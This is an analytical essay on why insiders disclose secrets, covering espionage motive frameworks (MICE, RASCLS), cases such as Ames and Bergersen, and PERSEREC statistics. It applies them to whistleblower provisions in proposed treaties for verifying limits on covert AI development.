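# Why insiders reveal secrets, and which motives would move staff of a covert AI program

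## Secret AI programs and the people who could reveal them

A covert AI program is AI development that a state or a company hides because an agreement or a law forbids or limits it. An insider is anyone whose job gives them access to the program's secrets. This includes the researchers who design the model and can include a technician who maintains the chips or an accountant who pays for the electricity. No international agreement that caps AI development is in force, but researchers have drafted possible terms for one, which rely partly on insiders to report a party that cheats.

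States would sign such an agreement because they think advanced AI endangers everyone, through weapons, accidents or systems that escape human control. A state that stops while its rival carries on in secret gives up its position without becoming safer. Before signing, states may therefore insist on verification, meaning checks that each party keeps the rules, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND.

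Many of the proposed checks involve monitoring computing hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty that relies on this fact. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of AI far smarter than humans. Their draft forbids any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. They expect inspectors to find a data center of 100,000 such chips easily, and probably one of 10,000 as easily. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100. But they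 calculate that 1,000 chips would exceed the training limit in about twelve days, and 100 chips in about four months.

Research leaves even less visible evidence. The draft also bans work on better training methods, since these let a developer do more with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper on how to police that ban, cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100 chips supply. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. To find violations this small, inspectors would depend heavily on the people who know about them.

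### What the proposals expect of staff

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. In a whistleblower program, staff report violations. In an interview, inspectors question staff and hope that those who lie will contradict each other or the record. National intelligence is the spying that states already do through human sources, intercepted signals and hacking, and it can work without the suspected state's cooperation. All three depend on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. To show how large the groups are, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers named in their technical papers: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The lists probably omit many others who could notice signs of a violation, such as builders, maintenance crews and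 suppliers' staff.

Their whistleblower program would have inspectors secure an office near the workplace, because encrypted messaging does not help an employee who works under a camera or on a computer that the state has compromised. The agreement would require the employer to send relevant staff there at regular intervals. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked. Each employee would use a supervised computer, whose screen nobody else could see, to read the employer's declarations about her work, and would then tell the inspectors whether they were true.

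This last step widens the pool of useful witnesses, because an employee who does not know of any violation can still notice that the declaration does not match her daily work. An employer might send impostors, but the inspectors could test whether visitors know their supposed jobs, and any impostor could reveal the deception. Baker and colleagues still rate the effectiveness of all three human layers as unclear. A determined state could use compartmentation, which means dividing a secret so that few people know the whole, and could pick accomplices loyal enough to lie.

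Asylum was part of these plans early on. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI catalogue of possible checks, list asylum guarantees for whistleblowers, reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places with safety guaranteed. They rate the feasibility of whistleblower programs and interviews as high and think governments could have both ready within a year. That rating concerns how quickly governments could set up the programs, and whether anyone would use them is a separate, harder question.

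Scher and colleagues turned these ideas into treaty language. Article X of their draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with family members and close associates whom the report puts at risk. The draft voids confidentiality agreements that would block such a report, treats retaliation against a whistleblower as a breach of the treaty, and requires parties to offer asylum and safe-conduct travel documents. Scher and colleagues present these clauses as fixing a gap in the nuclear precedent, because in their reading neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor its inspection system protects informants from government retaliation.

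They expect people to use the protection because staff of a secret program may themselves fear superintelligence, so the treaty only has to make speaking up safer and easier. They add that states will probably sign such a treaty only when alarm about AI is widespread, and that there will likely be whistleblowers under those conditions. In their comparison of ways to find hidden chips in another country, they rate whistleblower programs as very useful for clusters of every size from 16 chips upward.

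There are two reasons to doubt that argument. First, a secret program's leaders choose its staff, so the staff are not a random sample of an alarmed population. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that even a carefully compartmentalized state project needs many people. Second, an engineer who fears superintelligence may fear a rival's version most, and may see her own government's secret program as protection against it. Her fear would then give her a reason to stay. Evidence about AI companies is needed to judge how far fear of AI has moved real employees.

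Of the proposed incentives, money raises the most reservations. Baker and colleagues include financial rewards, but only for allegations that inspectors can confirm, to discourage invented ones. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The treaty's drafters treat payment as an option and warn that other states may see it as paying citizens to turn against their own countries.

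In his 2026 paper, Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, eight of them aimed at covert projects, and ranks whistleblowers first among those eight. He concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would likely be the most effective ways to detect a hidden program. His ranking is an informal judgment of costs and benefits. The four proposals are also not four independent opinions, because Scher wrote or co-wrote three of them and the 2026 paper uses the 2025 draft treaty as its framework.

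Inspectors would need insiders most when a program is small, but a small program has few of them. Automation makes this problem worse. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most AI research, a violator will still need computing power but not human experts. Baker and colleagues are a little more hopeful, because people must still give the orders and build and repair the data centers. But a repair crew knows less than a research team, and the crew's reports will be easier to deny.

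### Four ways for a secret to get out

Disclosure here means deliberately revealing a program's existence or nature to outsiders. A slip of the tongue in an interview does not count, although someone who wants to talk could easily pass off a deliberate disclosure in a compulsory interview as a slip. Disclosure can take four forms. Espionage is passing secrets to a foreign state. Leaking is passing them to the press or the public without permission. Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Defection is leaving one's country for another and taking knowledge of its secrets along.

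In a hypothetical case, an engineer looks after the network in a data center that its owner has declared as civilian, with chips that only run existing models for paying customers. Running a finished model needs little traffic between distant groups of chips, but training a new one needs a great deal because the chips must keep exchanging updates. For three weeks she sees the second kind of traffic across a block of 4,000 chips, and a colleague tells her that the job belongs to a team that isn't on any customer list. If the chips are H100s, then by the draft treaty's figures the block passed the forbidden threshold after about three days, before she was sure of the violation. She has the traffic logs and the hall number, but she doesn't know what the model is for or who ordered it.

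Suppose first that she gives the logs to an officer of a foreign intelligence service. The service can probably check more of her story than any other recipient could, because it can compare her account with satellite images and intercepted messages and ask her to go back and look again. Each time she goes back, her own government has another chance to catch her, and governments treat spying for a rival as one of the gravest crimes. The service may also keep what it learns secret, since publishing the logs could expose her. Other countries then have to take its word, which is why Baker and colleagues count intelligence as the layer that is harder for third parties to verify.

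A journalist can establish that the engineer works where she says, show the logs to an outside expert and look for a second employee to confirm them, but cannot demand to see the hall. The owner learns of the leak when the reporter asks for comment or the story runs, and can then start deleting evidence. The engineer faces dismissal or prosecution if her employer identifies her, which is easier because few people had access to the logs. But a published story reaches the whole world at once, and no single government can suppress it.

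If she reports the program, the outcome depends heavily on who receives the report. Her employer's compliance office could check all her claims on site, but senior managers may be running the program. A national regulator has legal powers, but they are of little use if the same government ordered the training. An international inspectorate can compare her logs with the owner's declaration and request an inspection. The draft treaty would require the host state to open the site within 24 hours of the request, and officials could watch the site and inspect vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

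Two clauses of that draft weaken this route in the United States and China, where it matters most. An inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are those two countries, so on a plain reading either could block a visit to its own territory. The treaty's technical body must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both governments. A separate clause protects the whistleblower's identity, but if the data center is in either country, her government would probably read her report without her name on it, and few people could have written it. The draft partly addresses this by having each power run independent verification, but an insider who reported to the other power's verifiers would be close to committing espionage.

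Finally, she could fly to a conference abroad and ask for asylum. Her hosts can question her for months and test her on details that only a real network engineer would know. But they cannot send her back for another look, so her knowledge starts to go out of date the day she leaves. Her employer will notice that she is gone and may move the work. She is in danger while getting out, and after that the danger falls on whoever stays behind, which is why the drafters extend asylum to families.

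The differences between these routes are partly legal. A country's courts might treat an insider's report to international inspectors as espionage, unless the country had signed a treaty that says otherwise. Baker and colleagues distinguish the routes by consent, since a state may accept a formal whistleblower program as legitimate and let its staff talk to inspectors in private, but would hardly do the same for a foreign spy service.

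### Which motives, which route, how often

Because the routes require different things of a person, they plausibly attract different people. An insider who wants money has little to gain from going to a newspaper, while one who wants the program stopped has reason to distrust a spy service, which might prefer to watch it quietly. These are guesses, and testing them requires evidence about which motives lead insiders to which route. Intelligence officers have long sorted the motives for spying into money, ideology, coercion and ego. How often insiders disclose at all also matters, because even a small yearly chance per insider can add up across a staff of hundreds. Numerical estimates of exposure start with this calculation.

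The evidence on secret AI programs and the people who could reveal them is indirect. No staff are publicly known to have exposed a covert AI program, and without a treaty to break, states have had little reason to run the kind that treaty drafters fear. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities likely did not exist, though outsiders would have difficulty detecting a well-hidden one.

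The available record instead covers people who held other secrets: convicted spies, leakers, corporate and government whistleblowers, and scientists in weapons programs. It is skewed because it omits spies who were never caught and most of the colleagues who knew as much and said nothing. A list of motives among people who talked therefore cannot show how many others felt the same resentment or fear and kept the secret.

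## Theories of why people spy: MICE and its successors

Most theories of why insiders give away secrets are about espionage, because intelligence services have spent decades trying to recruit spies abroad and prevent spying at home. Their standard explanation is MICE, an acronym for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego.

The MICE list is usually said to have first appeared in print in *On the Wrong Side* (1988), the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. In *The Psychology of Espionage* (2016), David Charney, a psychiatrist who has interviewed convicted American spies, and John Irvin, a former CIA case officer who recruited and ran agents, write only that the list "appears" to start there, and suspect that the idea was familiar earlier. ChinaFile traces the acronym to the FBI, and D'Souza (2023), in *The secret's out*, traces it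 to the KGB, but neither gives a source. Levchenko's career would fit a KGB origin, but the four words spell "mice" in English but not in Russian, so the KGB probably did not invent the acronym itself. None of these possible originators was a researcher, and Charney and Irvin describe the list as conventional wisdom with no scientific study behind it.

The letters have also never had quite fixed meanings. The C covers blackmail, but also cases where someone who has made a mistake turns to a foreign service for help in escaping punishment. Charney and Irvin read Levchenko's "ego" as a desire for challenge, adventure and excitement. Later users stretched the word to include vanity, wounded pride and revenge. Charney and Irvin suggest that ego could be the all-inclusive category, since money and ideology can both serve a person's opinion of himself, but a category that wide cannot distinguish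 spies from one another or from other people.

### The cases behind the letters

Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in 2013 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues for retiring MICE. It goes through the four motives with well-known cases and finds that none of them adequately explains why people spy.

His examples of spying for money are a Soviet officer and an American one. Pyotr Popov, a lieutenant colonel in Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), sold secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953 to support both a wife and a mistress. He probably earned a few thousand dollars in his whole career as a spy, and he spent it carefully. George Blake, a British officer who worked for Moscow, most likely betrayed him, and the Soviets shot him. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, received an estimated $2.7 million from Moscow between 1985 and his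 arrest in 1994. On a salary below $70,000, he paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a new Jaguar to work. This spending helped to expose him, and he received a life sentence.

Burkett doubts that either man thought a few good years were worth the consequences, and infers that money was not their only motive. He may be right, but the inference is weak because many spies do not expect to be caught. Wilder (2017) reports in *The Psychology of Espionage* that many told investigators after their arrest that they had been certain of avoiding capture. Someone with that certainty can spy for money alone. Burkett also uses figures that stop at 1989 to show that money is a common motive, although his source, Herbig (2008), records a steep fall in spying purely for money after that in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*.

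Burkett's three ideological spies took little or no money. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer whom some saw as a future head of MI6, spied for the Soviet Union without pay from 1933 until he fled there in the early 1960s. Ana Belén Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and lived on her government salary. Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel, worked jointly for the CIA and MI6 from 1961 to 1963, with only a promise that they would look after him if he moved to the West. Belief might explain why Philby and Montes started, but Burkett thinks something more is needed to explain how they kept going for so long inside a system they opposed, and even won promotion from the people they were betraying.

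Ideological motives are also hard to verify. Charney and Irvin note that a spy may use an ideology to rationalise a betrayal that has other causes. Philby and Montes spied for years without pay, which is therefore better evidence of belief than their own statements. It rules out greed, but pride could still have been a motive.

Burkett thinks coercion is a poor way to recruit, because an agent who works under threat is angry and resentful and does just enough to escape punishment. Meeting him is also dangerous, since a case officer abroad may be breaking local law and the agent has many chances to double-cross or attack the officer. American police and FBI officers can offer an informant a choice between jail and cooperation, but CIA training discourages the method. Charney and Irvin also consider coercion the least reliable way to recruit, and expect a coerced spy to break free as soon as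 he can. Coercion also seems to be rare, at least among Americans caught spying. In a 2008 report, Herbig found no case after 1980 in which it was the only or main motive.

Burkett gives little weight to excitement as an ego motive, because an agent's life is mostly dull. The agent has to keep doing the job that gives him access while secretly doing a second one. Wounded pride is more common, often combined with a wish for revenge. Burkett's examples include a disgruntled diplomat, a military officer who missed promotion because he would not play politics, and a law enforcement official who has to moonlight as a security guard. He accepts that such grievances can start someone spying, but doubts that they can keep him at it for decades.

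The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, split up this overloaded category. The Pentagon set up the centre after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, a Navy warrant officer who had run a spy ring for the Soviet Union. In a 1992 report, its researchers kept money, ideology and coercion, but replaced ego with disgruntlement, thrills or self-importance, and ingratiation, the wish to please another person. Ingratiation has no obvious place in MICE. Walker's son Michael, a sailor in the ring, testified that he spied "for the money and to please my father". East German intelligence sent men to court lonely secretaries in West German offices, and Charney and Irvin write that the women often spied out of real affection.

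PERSEREC's later reports also use a category called divided loyalties, which means putting another country or cause before the United States. It covers both a Communist believer and someone who helps the country he grew up in. The category is easier to apply to a case file, but it no longer separates belief from a sense of belonging.

### The rule against buying people

The 1942 recruiting guidance of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, ends with an order, in capital letters, not to try to buy people. OSS officers in occupied countries appealed mainly to patriotism, and their trainers told them to suit the appeal to the person, for example by making a religious argument to a priest. Burkett reports that the warning against buying people lost much of its force in the Cold War, and that money is now the first motive a case officer thinks of.

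He explains the difference partly by the free-rider problem. A spy bears the risk alone, but if his side wins, people who did nothing share the benefit, so it is safer to let someone else act. The problem was easier to overcome in wartime. The enemy was visible, and as the war turned against Germany and its allies, people in occupied countries felt growing pressure to prove they had taken some part in resistance. A Soviet colonel in 1953 faced no such pressure from his neighbours. Money helps in his case because only the person who acts receives it.

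An engineer who discovers a covert AI program is in a position more like the colonel's. Everyone the program endangers benefits if someone exposes it, so each of her colleagues can hope that somebody else will. The financial rewards that Baker and colleagues propose would help to offset this incentive to wait.

Burkett's main complaint about MICE is that it leads officers to misread the people they work with. An officer who decides that an agent is motivated by money may treat a committed person as hired help. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, an operations officer of the early Cold War, who often saw American case officers cut off an agent's funds to enforce discipline. Agents who gave in became mere pensioners, and their information often became very unreliable. Burkett thinks a list of weaknesses encourages officers to seek control over their agents and eventually to see them as flawed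 people who need punishing. He adds that recruiters now often pursue people outside governments, whose competing loyalties to family, tribe, religion and nation do not fit neatly into MICE's four categories.

### How a relationship produces commitment

Burkett proposes replacing MICE with RASCLS, which stands for reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment, liking and social proof. The psychologist Robert Cialdini set out these six principles in *Influence* (1984), and Burkett's colleague Steve Kleinman arranged them into the acronym. Cialdini argues that people cannot weigh every request from scratch, so they rely on shortcuts that usually serve them well. Each shortcut makes people more likely to agree in certain situations, and salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters learn to exploit this.

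Applied to espionage, this theory describes how a relationship can create a motive or strengthen a weak one. Reciprocation is the urge to repay what someone has given, including concessions. A Boy Scout once asked Cialdini to buy a five-dollar circus ticket, then offered him a one-dollar chocolate bar instead. Cialdini says he doesn't like chocolate, but he bought two bars because the boy seemed to have made a concession and he felt he owed one in return. Liking makes people more willing to trust someone who resembles them, and a spy has a further reason for attachment, since the handler may be the only person who knows about his double life. The handler's authority comes from his position and from seeing more of the operation than the agent does.

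Commitment, the need to stay consistent, explains why small steps lead to large ones. Burkett's example is the treatment of captured American airmen in the Korean War. Their captors first got them to admit in public that life in the United States was not perfect, then had them write the admission down, expand on it and defend it. According to Burkett, many of the men, though not all, came to believe for a time that they had committed war crimes, because each new statement had to fit the last.

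The remaining two principles are scarcity and social proof. Scarcity makes an opportunity seem more valuable when it is about to disappear, which weakens the temptation to wait for others to act. Social proof means that people judge what is right by watching what others do. It ought to be weak among spies, who cannot watch each other, but Burkett argues that the handler and the organisation behind him supply it. He combines social proof with commitment to explain why Penkovsky went on spying after the Soviet authorities were clearly closing in, since people who have sacrificed a great deal for a belief will go to great lengths to keep it.

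Burkett then returns to his two money cases. Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter, strongly reminded Popov of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Kisevalter gave him the money he needed, helped him look competent at his official job, and reinforced his feeling that the Soviet state had betrayed Russia's peasants. In this version, friendship and political grievance motivated Popov along with money.

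Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to sell information once, for $50,000, because he feared bankruptcy. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and insisted that the KGB's only concern was his safety. Cherkashin added that the KGB could not protect Ames from informers whose names it did not know, and Ames wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Burkett thinks flattery and a sense of partnership influenced him.

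But this scene comes from Cherkashin's own memoir, and a former spymaster has reason to credit his own skill. Wilder gives a simpler explanation. In his account, Ames made a calculated decision to name people who could warn the Americans about him, so he did not need to like Cherkashin to write the list.

Burkett considers RASCLS sounder than MICE because decades of experiments in social psychology support it. But the experiments he describes tested whether people would agree to a small request after hearing a larger one, and nobody in them risked prison or death. His evidence from espionage itself consists of the same famous cases, retold with a longer list of principles. He does not say how many officials accepted the same favours and friendship from a case officer and then refused to spy, so readers cannot tell how much the relationship contributed.

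### Motive as one condition among several

A person can have a motive for years without acting on it. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, a later report in the PERSEREC series, Katherine Herbig (2017) lists motive among the preconditions she considers common to most crimes, along with opportunity, means, and a lack of internal or external constraints. Internal constraints would include conscience and fear, and external ones locked rooms, access logs and watchful colleagues. Often there is also a trigger, an event that pushes someone to act on an intention.

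Herbig takes her account of triggers from Terry Thompson, a CIA psychologist. Thompson thinks a prospective spy struggles with a crisis while tension builds, until some event, usually a bad one, makes espionage look like the solution. She gives the example of a person going through a divorce who has thought about selling secrets and resisted, until one more lawyer's bill arrives.

A strong motive does not produce espionage on its own, because the conditions work together. A resentful engineer with no access has nothing to give away, and conscience or a vigilant supervisor may still stop one who has access. This helps explain why so many people with debts and grievances never spy. Security officers can also act on Herbig's list without judging anyone's character or motives, by restricting access or tightening supervision.

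Wilder's similar scheme has three elements: personality dysfunctions, a personal crisis, and an easy opportunity. Opportunity includes an interested customer as well as access to secrets. The elements reinforce one another. A difficult personality brings more crises with work, family and money, and the crises make the personality worse. A foreign officer may also aggravate a crisis to make the person easier to recruit.

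Her scheme covers only spies who act mainly for themselves. She acknowledges that a few people spy reluctantly, out of moral duty, but she leaves them out. Treaty drafters are counting on people much like these, staff who fear what they are building. A theory based on personality disorder and private crisis may not describe them.

### A weapons analyst and an engineer

Gregg Bergersen's case, which Herbig describes at length, shows how the schemes differ when applied to one technical insider. Bergersen was a Navy veteran who analysed weapons for the Pentagon agency that oversees foreign sales of military equipment. In 2006 he met Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman collecting information for a Chinese government contact. Bergersen was thinking of retiring and hoped for a lucrative consulting job, and Kuo said he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners.

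Kuo took Bergersen to restaurants and on trips to Las Vegas, where he paid for Bergersen's gambling. Kuo first asked to see openly available reports and plans from the office, and later asked for restricted and classified documents. An FBI camera in a rental car filmed Kuo tucking a bundle of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen complained that he would go to jail if anyone found out, and Kuo promised that he would only take notes. Bergersen believed throughout that the information was going to Taiwan. The FBI arrested both men in February 2008, and Bergersen received a 57-month sentence.

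An analyst using MICE would list Bergersen's motives as money and perhaps ego, because the partnership promised him a new status. Herbig also puts money first, although Bergersen denied that motive and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling. She adds his wish to please a generous friend, and the recognition and career boost he expected. These extra categories describe him better than the four in MICE, but they do not settle which motive mattered most, and Herbig concedes that ranking one person's motives is a subjective judgment.

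RASCLS fits the sequence of events closely. Kuo's hospitality made Bergersen feel indebted, their friendship made Kuo's requests easier to grant, and handing over harmless documents prepared Bergersen to hand over secret ones. On this account, Bergersen might never have spied if he had missed that party.

Herbig's conditions explain the case differently. Bergersen had a high clearance and could take documents out of his office. His fear of jail was an internal constraint, and Kuo weakened it by promising only to take notes. Believing the reports would go to a friendly government probably eased his conscience too. The external constraints failed until the FBI, while investigating a different Chinese espionage operation, found Kuo's name in a suspect's address book. No single event stands out as a trigger, though his coming retirement may have made the offer timely.

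The schemes therefore imply different ways of stopping him. If money was the cause, his employer should have looked into his gambling. If the relationship was the cause, the warning sign was a new friend who paid for everything. Under Herbig's conditions, stricter control of documents might have stopped him whatever his reasons.

Ben-Ami Kadish's case is harder to explain with MICE or RASCLS. He was a mechanical engineer at a US Army weapons centre in New Jersey who had grown up in British Palestine and fought for Israel's independence. From 1979 to 1985 he took home about 150 classified documents, including material on nuclear weapons, for an Israeli official to photograph in his basement. He took no money at the time, and told the judge that he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. Under MICE his motive counts as ideology, though he was loyal to a country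 and professed no particular doctrine. He stayed in touch with his handler for more than twenty years, so the relationship mattered to him, but his loyalty to Israel came before it, and RASCLS does not explain where that loyalty came from.

### Sorting after the fact

People who still use MICE often concede that it is loose. *The art of agent-running*, a sympathetic essay in Engelsberg Ideas, says that several of the MICE motives usually apply to the same person. Irvin and Charney, writing separately, object more strongly. Irvin argues that the listed motives are only vehicles for a private one rooted in the spy's sense of self. Charney has concluded from long interviews with captured spies that the acronym does not suffice. Their alternative must rely on what spies say about themselves and is at least as hard to test as MICE.

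Charney and Irvin's more damaging objection is that an analyst can make almost any behaviour fit one of the letters once the person is in prison. Saying that Ames was greedy does not explain why other CIA officers with debts did not spy. A real test of MICE would be whether it could pick out future spies among people who have not yet spied, which is very difficult because espionage is so rare. Wilder gives a figure of 1,220,678 active top secret clearances in the United States in 2015. Suppose that 100 of those people were spies, and that a psychological test could identify 90 of them while wrongly flagging only one in a hundred of the rest. No such test exists, but even this one would flag about 12,200 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be a spy.

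Carson Eoyang made a related argument in 1994, which Charney and Irvin summarise. Screening for personality traits flags people who would never have spied and misses some who will, partly because spies and heroic patriots may have similar characteristics. Workplace safeguards can fail too, because trusted staff often learn how to get round them. Eoyang wanted to match the person with the situation, but did not think it would be quick or easy.

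RASCLS makes a more definite claim about how spying develops, but it requires a recruiter. Most of the Americans in Herbig's 2017 data who began spying since 1990 volunteered. Ames had decided to sell secrets before he met Cherkashin, so their relationship can explain at most why he went further than he had planned. An insider who leaks to the press or reports to an inspectorate may have no handler. Commitment could still influence her if she takes small steps by herself, such as raising a concern with a manager and then keeping a copy of the reply.

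The six principles also apply to an insider's existing relationship with the program. Her employer pays her and may have given her the best work of her career. Her closest friends may work on the same project, she has signed promises of secrecy, and every day she sees colleagues who know what she knows and say nothing. Burkett treats these forces as tools for recruiters, but by his logic they would also help a covert program keep its staff quiet, and the program can use them for years before any inspector or foreign officer arrives.

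## What counts of espionage cases show

Writers on motive often discuss the same few spies, and a skilful writer can make a famous case fit almost any theory. Counting all the known cases gives a better idea of how common each motive is. The longest public count of American spies comes from PERSEREC, which has published four reports on its espionage database. The first, in 1992, covered 117 people, and *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150. The total reached 173 in Katherine Herbig's 2008 report and 209 in her 2017 report, which covers cases from 1947 to 2015.

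### Whom the database includes

PERSEREC's database includes anyone convicted of espionage, or of attempting or conspiring to commit it. It also includes people who were not convicted of espionage despite clear evidence, because they defected, killed themselves before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence such as mishandling classified documents. Unregistered agents of a foreign state count if they gathered information and at least meant to pass it on. The entries therefore range from John Walker, who betrayed Navy secrets for 20 years, to people whose only buyer was an undercover FBI agent.

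The coders work mainly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories, following a detailed codebook. When a person had several motives, the coders rank them as primary, secondary and tertiary. They prefer evidence from the time of the offence because captured spies tend to describe their own past favourably, but sometimes they have only a spy's later justification.

Herbig groups the 209 people by when they began spying, because she thinks the circumstances of the time influence the decision to spy. Of the 209, 68 began between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 between 1990 and 2015. She treats the 1980s separately because so many people started then, and because they were unusual in ways that affect the figures for motive.

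Of the 209, 62 had no security clearance when they started spying. The share without one was 18 percent among those who began before 1980 and 43 percent among those who began since 1990. Herbig's list of spies with unlikely jobs includes a pizza parlour clerk, a boat pilot and an airline gate agent. Twenty-one of the 62 worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets, and ten relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. A former employee could likewise expose a covert AI program from memory, and an employee's spouse could do so with the employee's help.

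Another 16 of the 62 passed only unclassified information, and 11 of those 16 began since 1990. Some were agents whom foreign governments used to collect public information or watch immigrant communities in the United States. Such agents are more likely to be motivated by loyalty to another country than an engineer who betrays her own project is. The recent figures for divided loyalties may therefore overstate how often people who hold secrets act from that motive.

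### Two ways to count a motive

Herbig counts motives in two ways. First, she assigns each person one motive, either their only one or the main one among several. The percentages here are shares of the people who began spying in each period.

| Strong motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
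| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

She then counts every motive the coders recorded, however minor, so someone with three motives appears three times. These percentages are shares of all motives recorded for the period.

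| Any recorded motive | Began 1947–1979 (100 motives) | Began 1980–1989 (129 motives) | Began 1990–2015 (134 motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 (41%) | 58 (45%) | 37 (28%) |
| Disgruntlement | 17 (17%) | 22 (17%) | 20 (15%) |
| Divided loyalties | 17 (17%) | 18 (14%) | 30 (22%) |
| Thrills | 10 (10%) | 10 (8%) | 5 (4%) |
| Coercion | 7 (7%) | 2 (2%) | 2 (2%) |
| Ingratiation | 6 (6%) | 12 (9%) | 22 (16%) |
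| Recognition or ego | 2 (2%) | 7 (5%) | 18 (13%) |

Money makes up 28 percent of the 134 motives recorded in cases since 1990, but the summary at the front of Herbig's report presents that figure as the share of people who had money as a motive. Each person is counted at most once under each motive, so the tally of 37 for money means it played some part in 37 of the 67 cases, or 55 percent. By the same calculation, it played a part in 60 percent of the cases that began before 1980 and 78 percent of those that began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties played a part in about a quarter of cases in both earlier periods and in 45 percent since 1990.

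Recent spies also have more recorded motives each, about two on average, compared with one and a half for those who began before 1980. Only a third had a single recorded motive, compared with two-thirds of the earlier group. People may now spy for more complicated reasons, or coders may have more material on recent cases. If coders have more material, part of money's decline as a share of all motives comes from their listing more minor motives beside it. This problem doesn't affect the shares of strong motives, because each person counts only once.

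Recognition, the database's closest match to the E (ego) in MICE, grew from 2 mentions to 18, but since 1990 it has been the strong motive of only one person. Ingratiation has 22 recent mentions and was the strong motive of 7 people. For most spies with either motive, coders judged something else more important. The wish to please is clear in the case of Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer who worked as a contractor at US Pacific Command in Hawaii. At 59 he began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student, and he emailed her classified defence information in answer to questions about her research. His lawyer told the court that he had done it for love.

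### Whether money replaced ideology

Many people believe that spies once acted from conviction and now act from greed. This has some basis if the comparison starts in the 1930s and 1940s, with Philby and the scientists who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The Americans who sold secrets in the 1980s look mercenary compared with them. Most spies of Philby's generation began spying before 1947, when PERSEREC's series starts.

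Within the series, though, money was already twice as common a motive as divided loyalties among people who began between 1947 and 1979. Its lead widened in the 1980s and then almost disappeared. Spying for money alone fell furthest. It was the motive of 29 percent of people who began before 1980, 35 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 10 percent of those who began later. The fall in money as a strong motive, from 63 to 37 percent, is about three times the standard error of the difference if one treats the cases as random samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in disgruntlement over the same period, from five people to ten, could easily be chance.

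Authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage in 1985 alone, and commentators at the time saw the 1980s peak as a sign of decline in the nation's values. Herbig's figures suggest that much of the peak came from a change in who was trying to spy. Nearly half of those who began in the 1980s were in uniform, and 56 percent were under 30. Many were junior servicemen who hoped to make some money and were bad at spying. The authorities stopped 39 percent of those who began in the 1980s before they had passed anything, compared with 9 percent of those who began earlier. Among the 1980s spies whose payment is known, 60 percent received nothing. The junior servicemen are a poor guide to the staff of a secret research program. People who began since 1990 are a better one, because 27 percent of them worked in scientific or professional jobs, up from 16 percent in the 1980s, and they were older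 and better educated.

The market for secrets also changed. The Soviet Union and its allies were the recipients in 83 percent of attempts by people who began before 1980, 66 percent in the 1980s and 13 percent since 1990. China is now the largest recipient, with 15 attempts, followed by Russia with 9 and Cuba with 7. Four spies who began before 1990 earned a million dollars from spying, all of them working for Communist governments, but nobody who began since then is known to have done so. If fewer buyers now pay well, fewer people would be tempted to sell, though Herbig does not test this.

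Her own explanation concerns loyalty. She thinks cheap travel and the internet help people keep up ties with other countries, and that more people with such ties now hold jobs with access to sensitive information. She also thinks her wider definition of espionage added more such cases.

The rise in divided loyalties is only partly a return of the ideological spy. Some recent spies served a doctrine. Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman who had converted to Islam, began writing to a jihadist website in London in 2000. Prosecutors said he sent it the route and weak points of his battle group, and he received a ten-year sentence. But in many other cases the spy is attached to a country of birth or ancestry. Even so, 65 percent of American spies were born in the United States, according to the Secrecy News (2008) account of the 2008 report.

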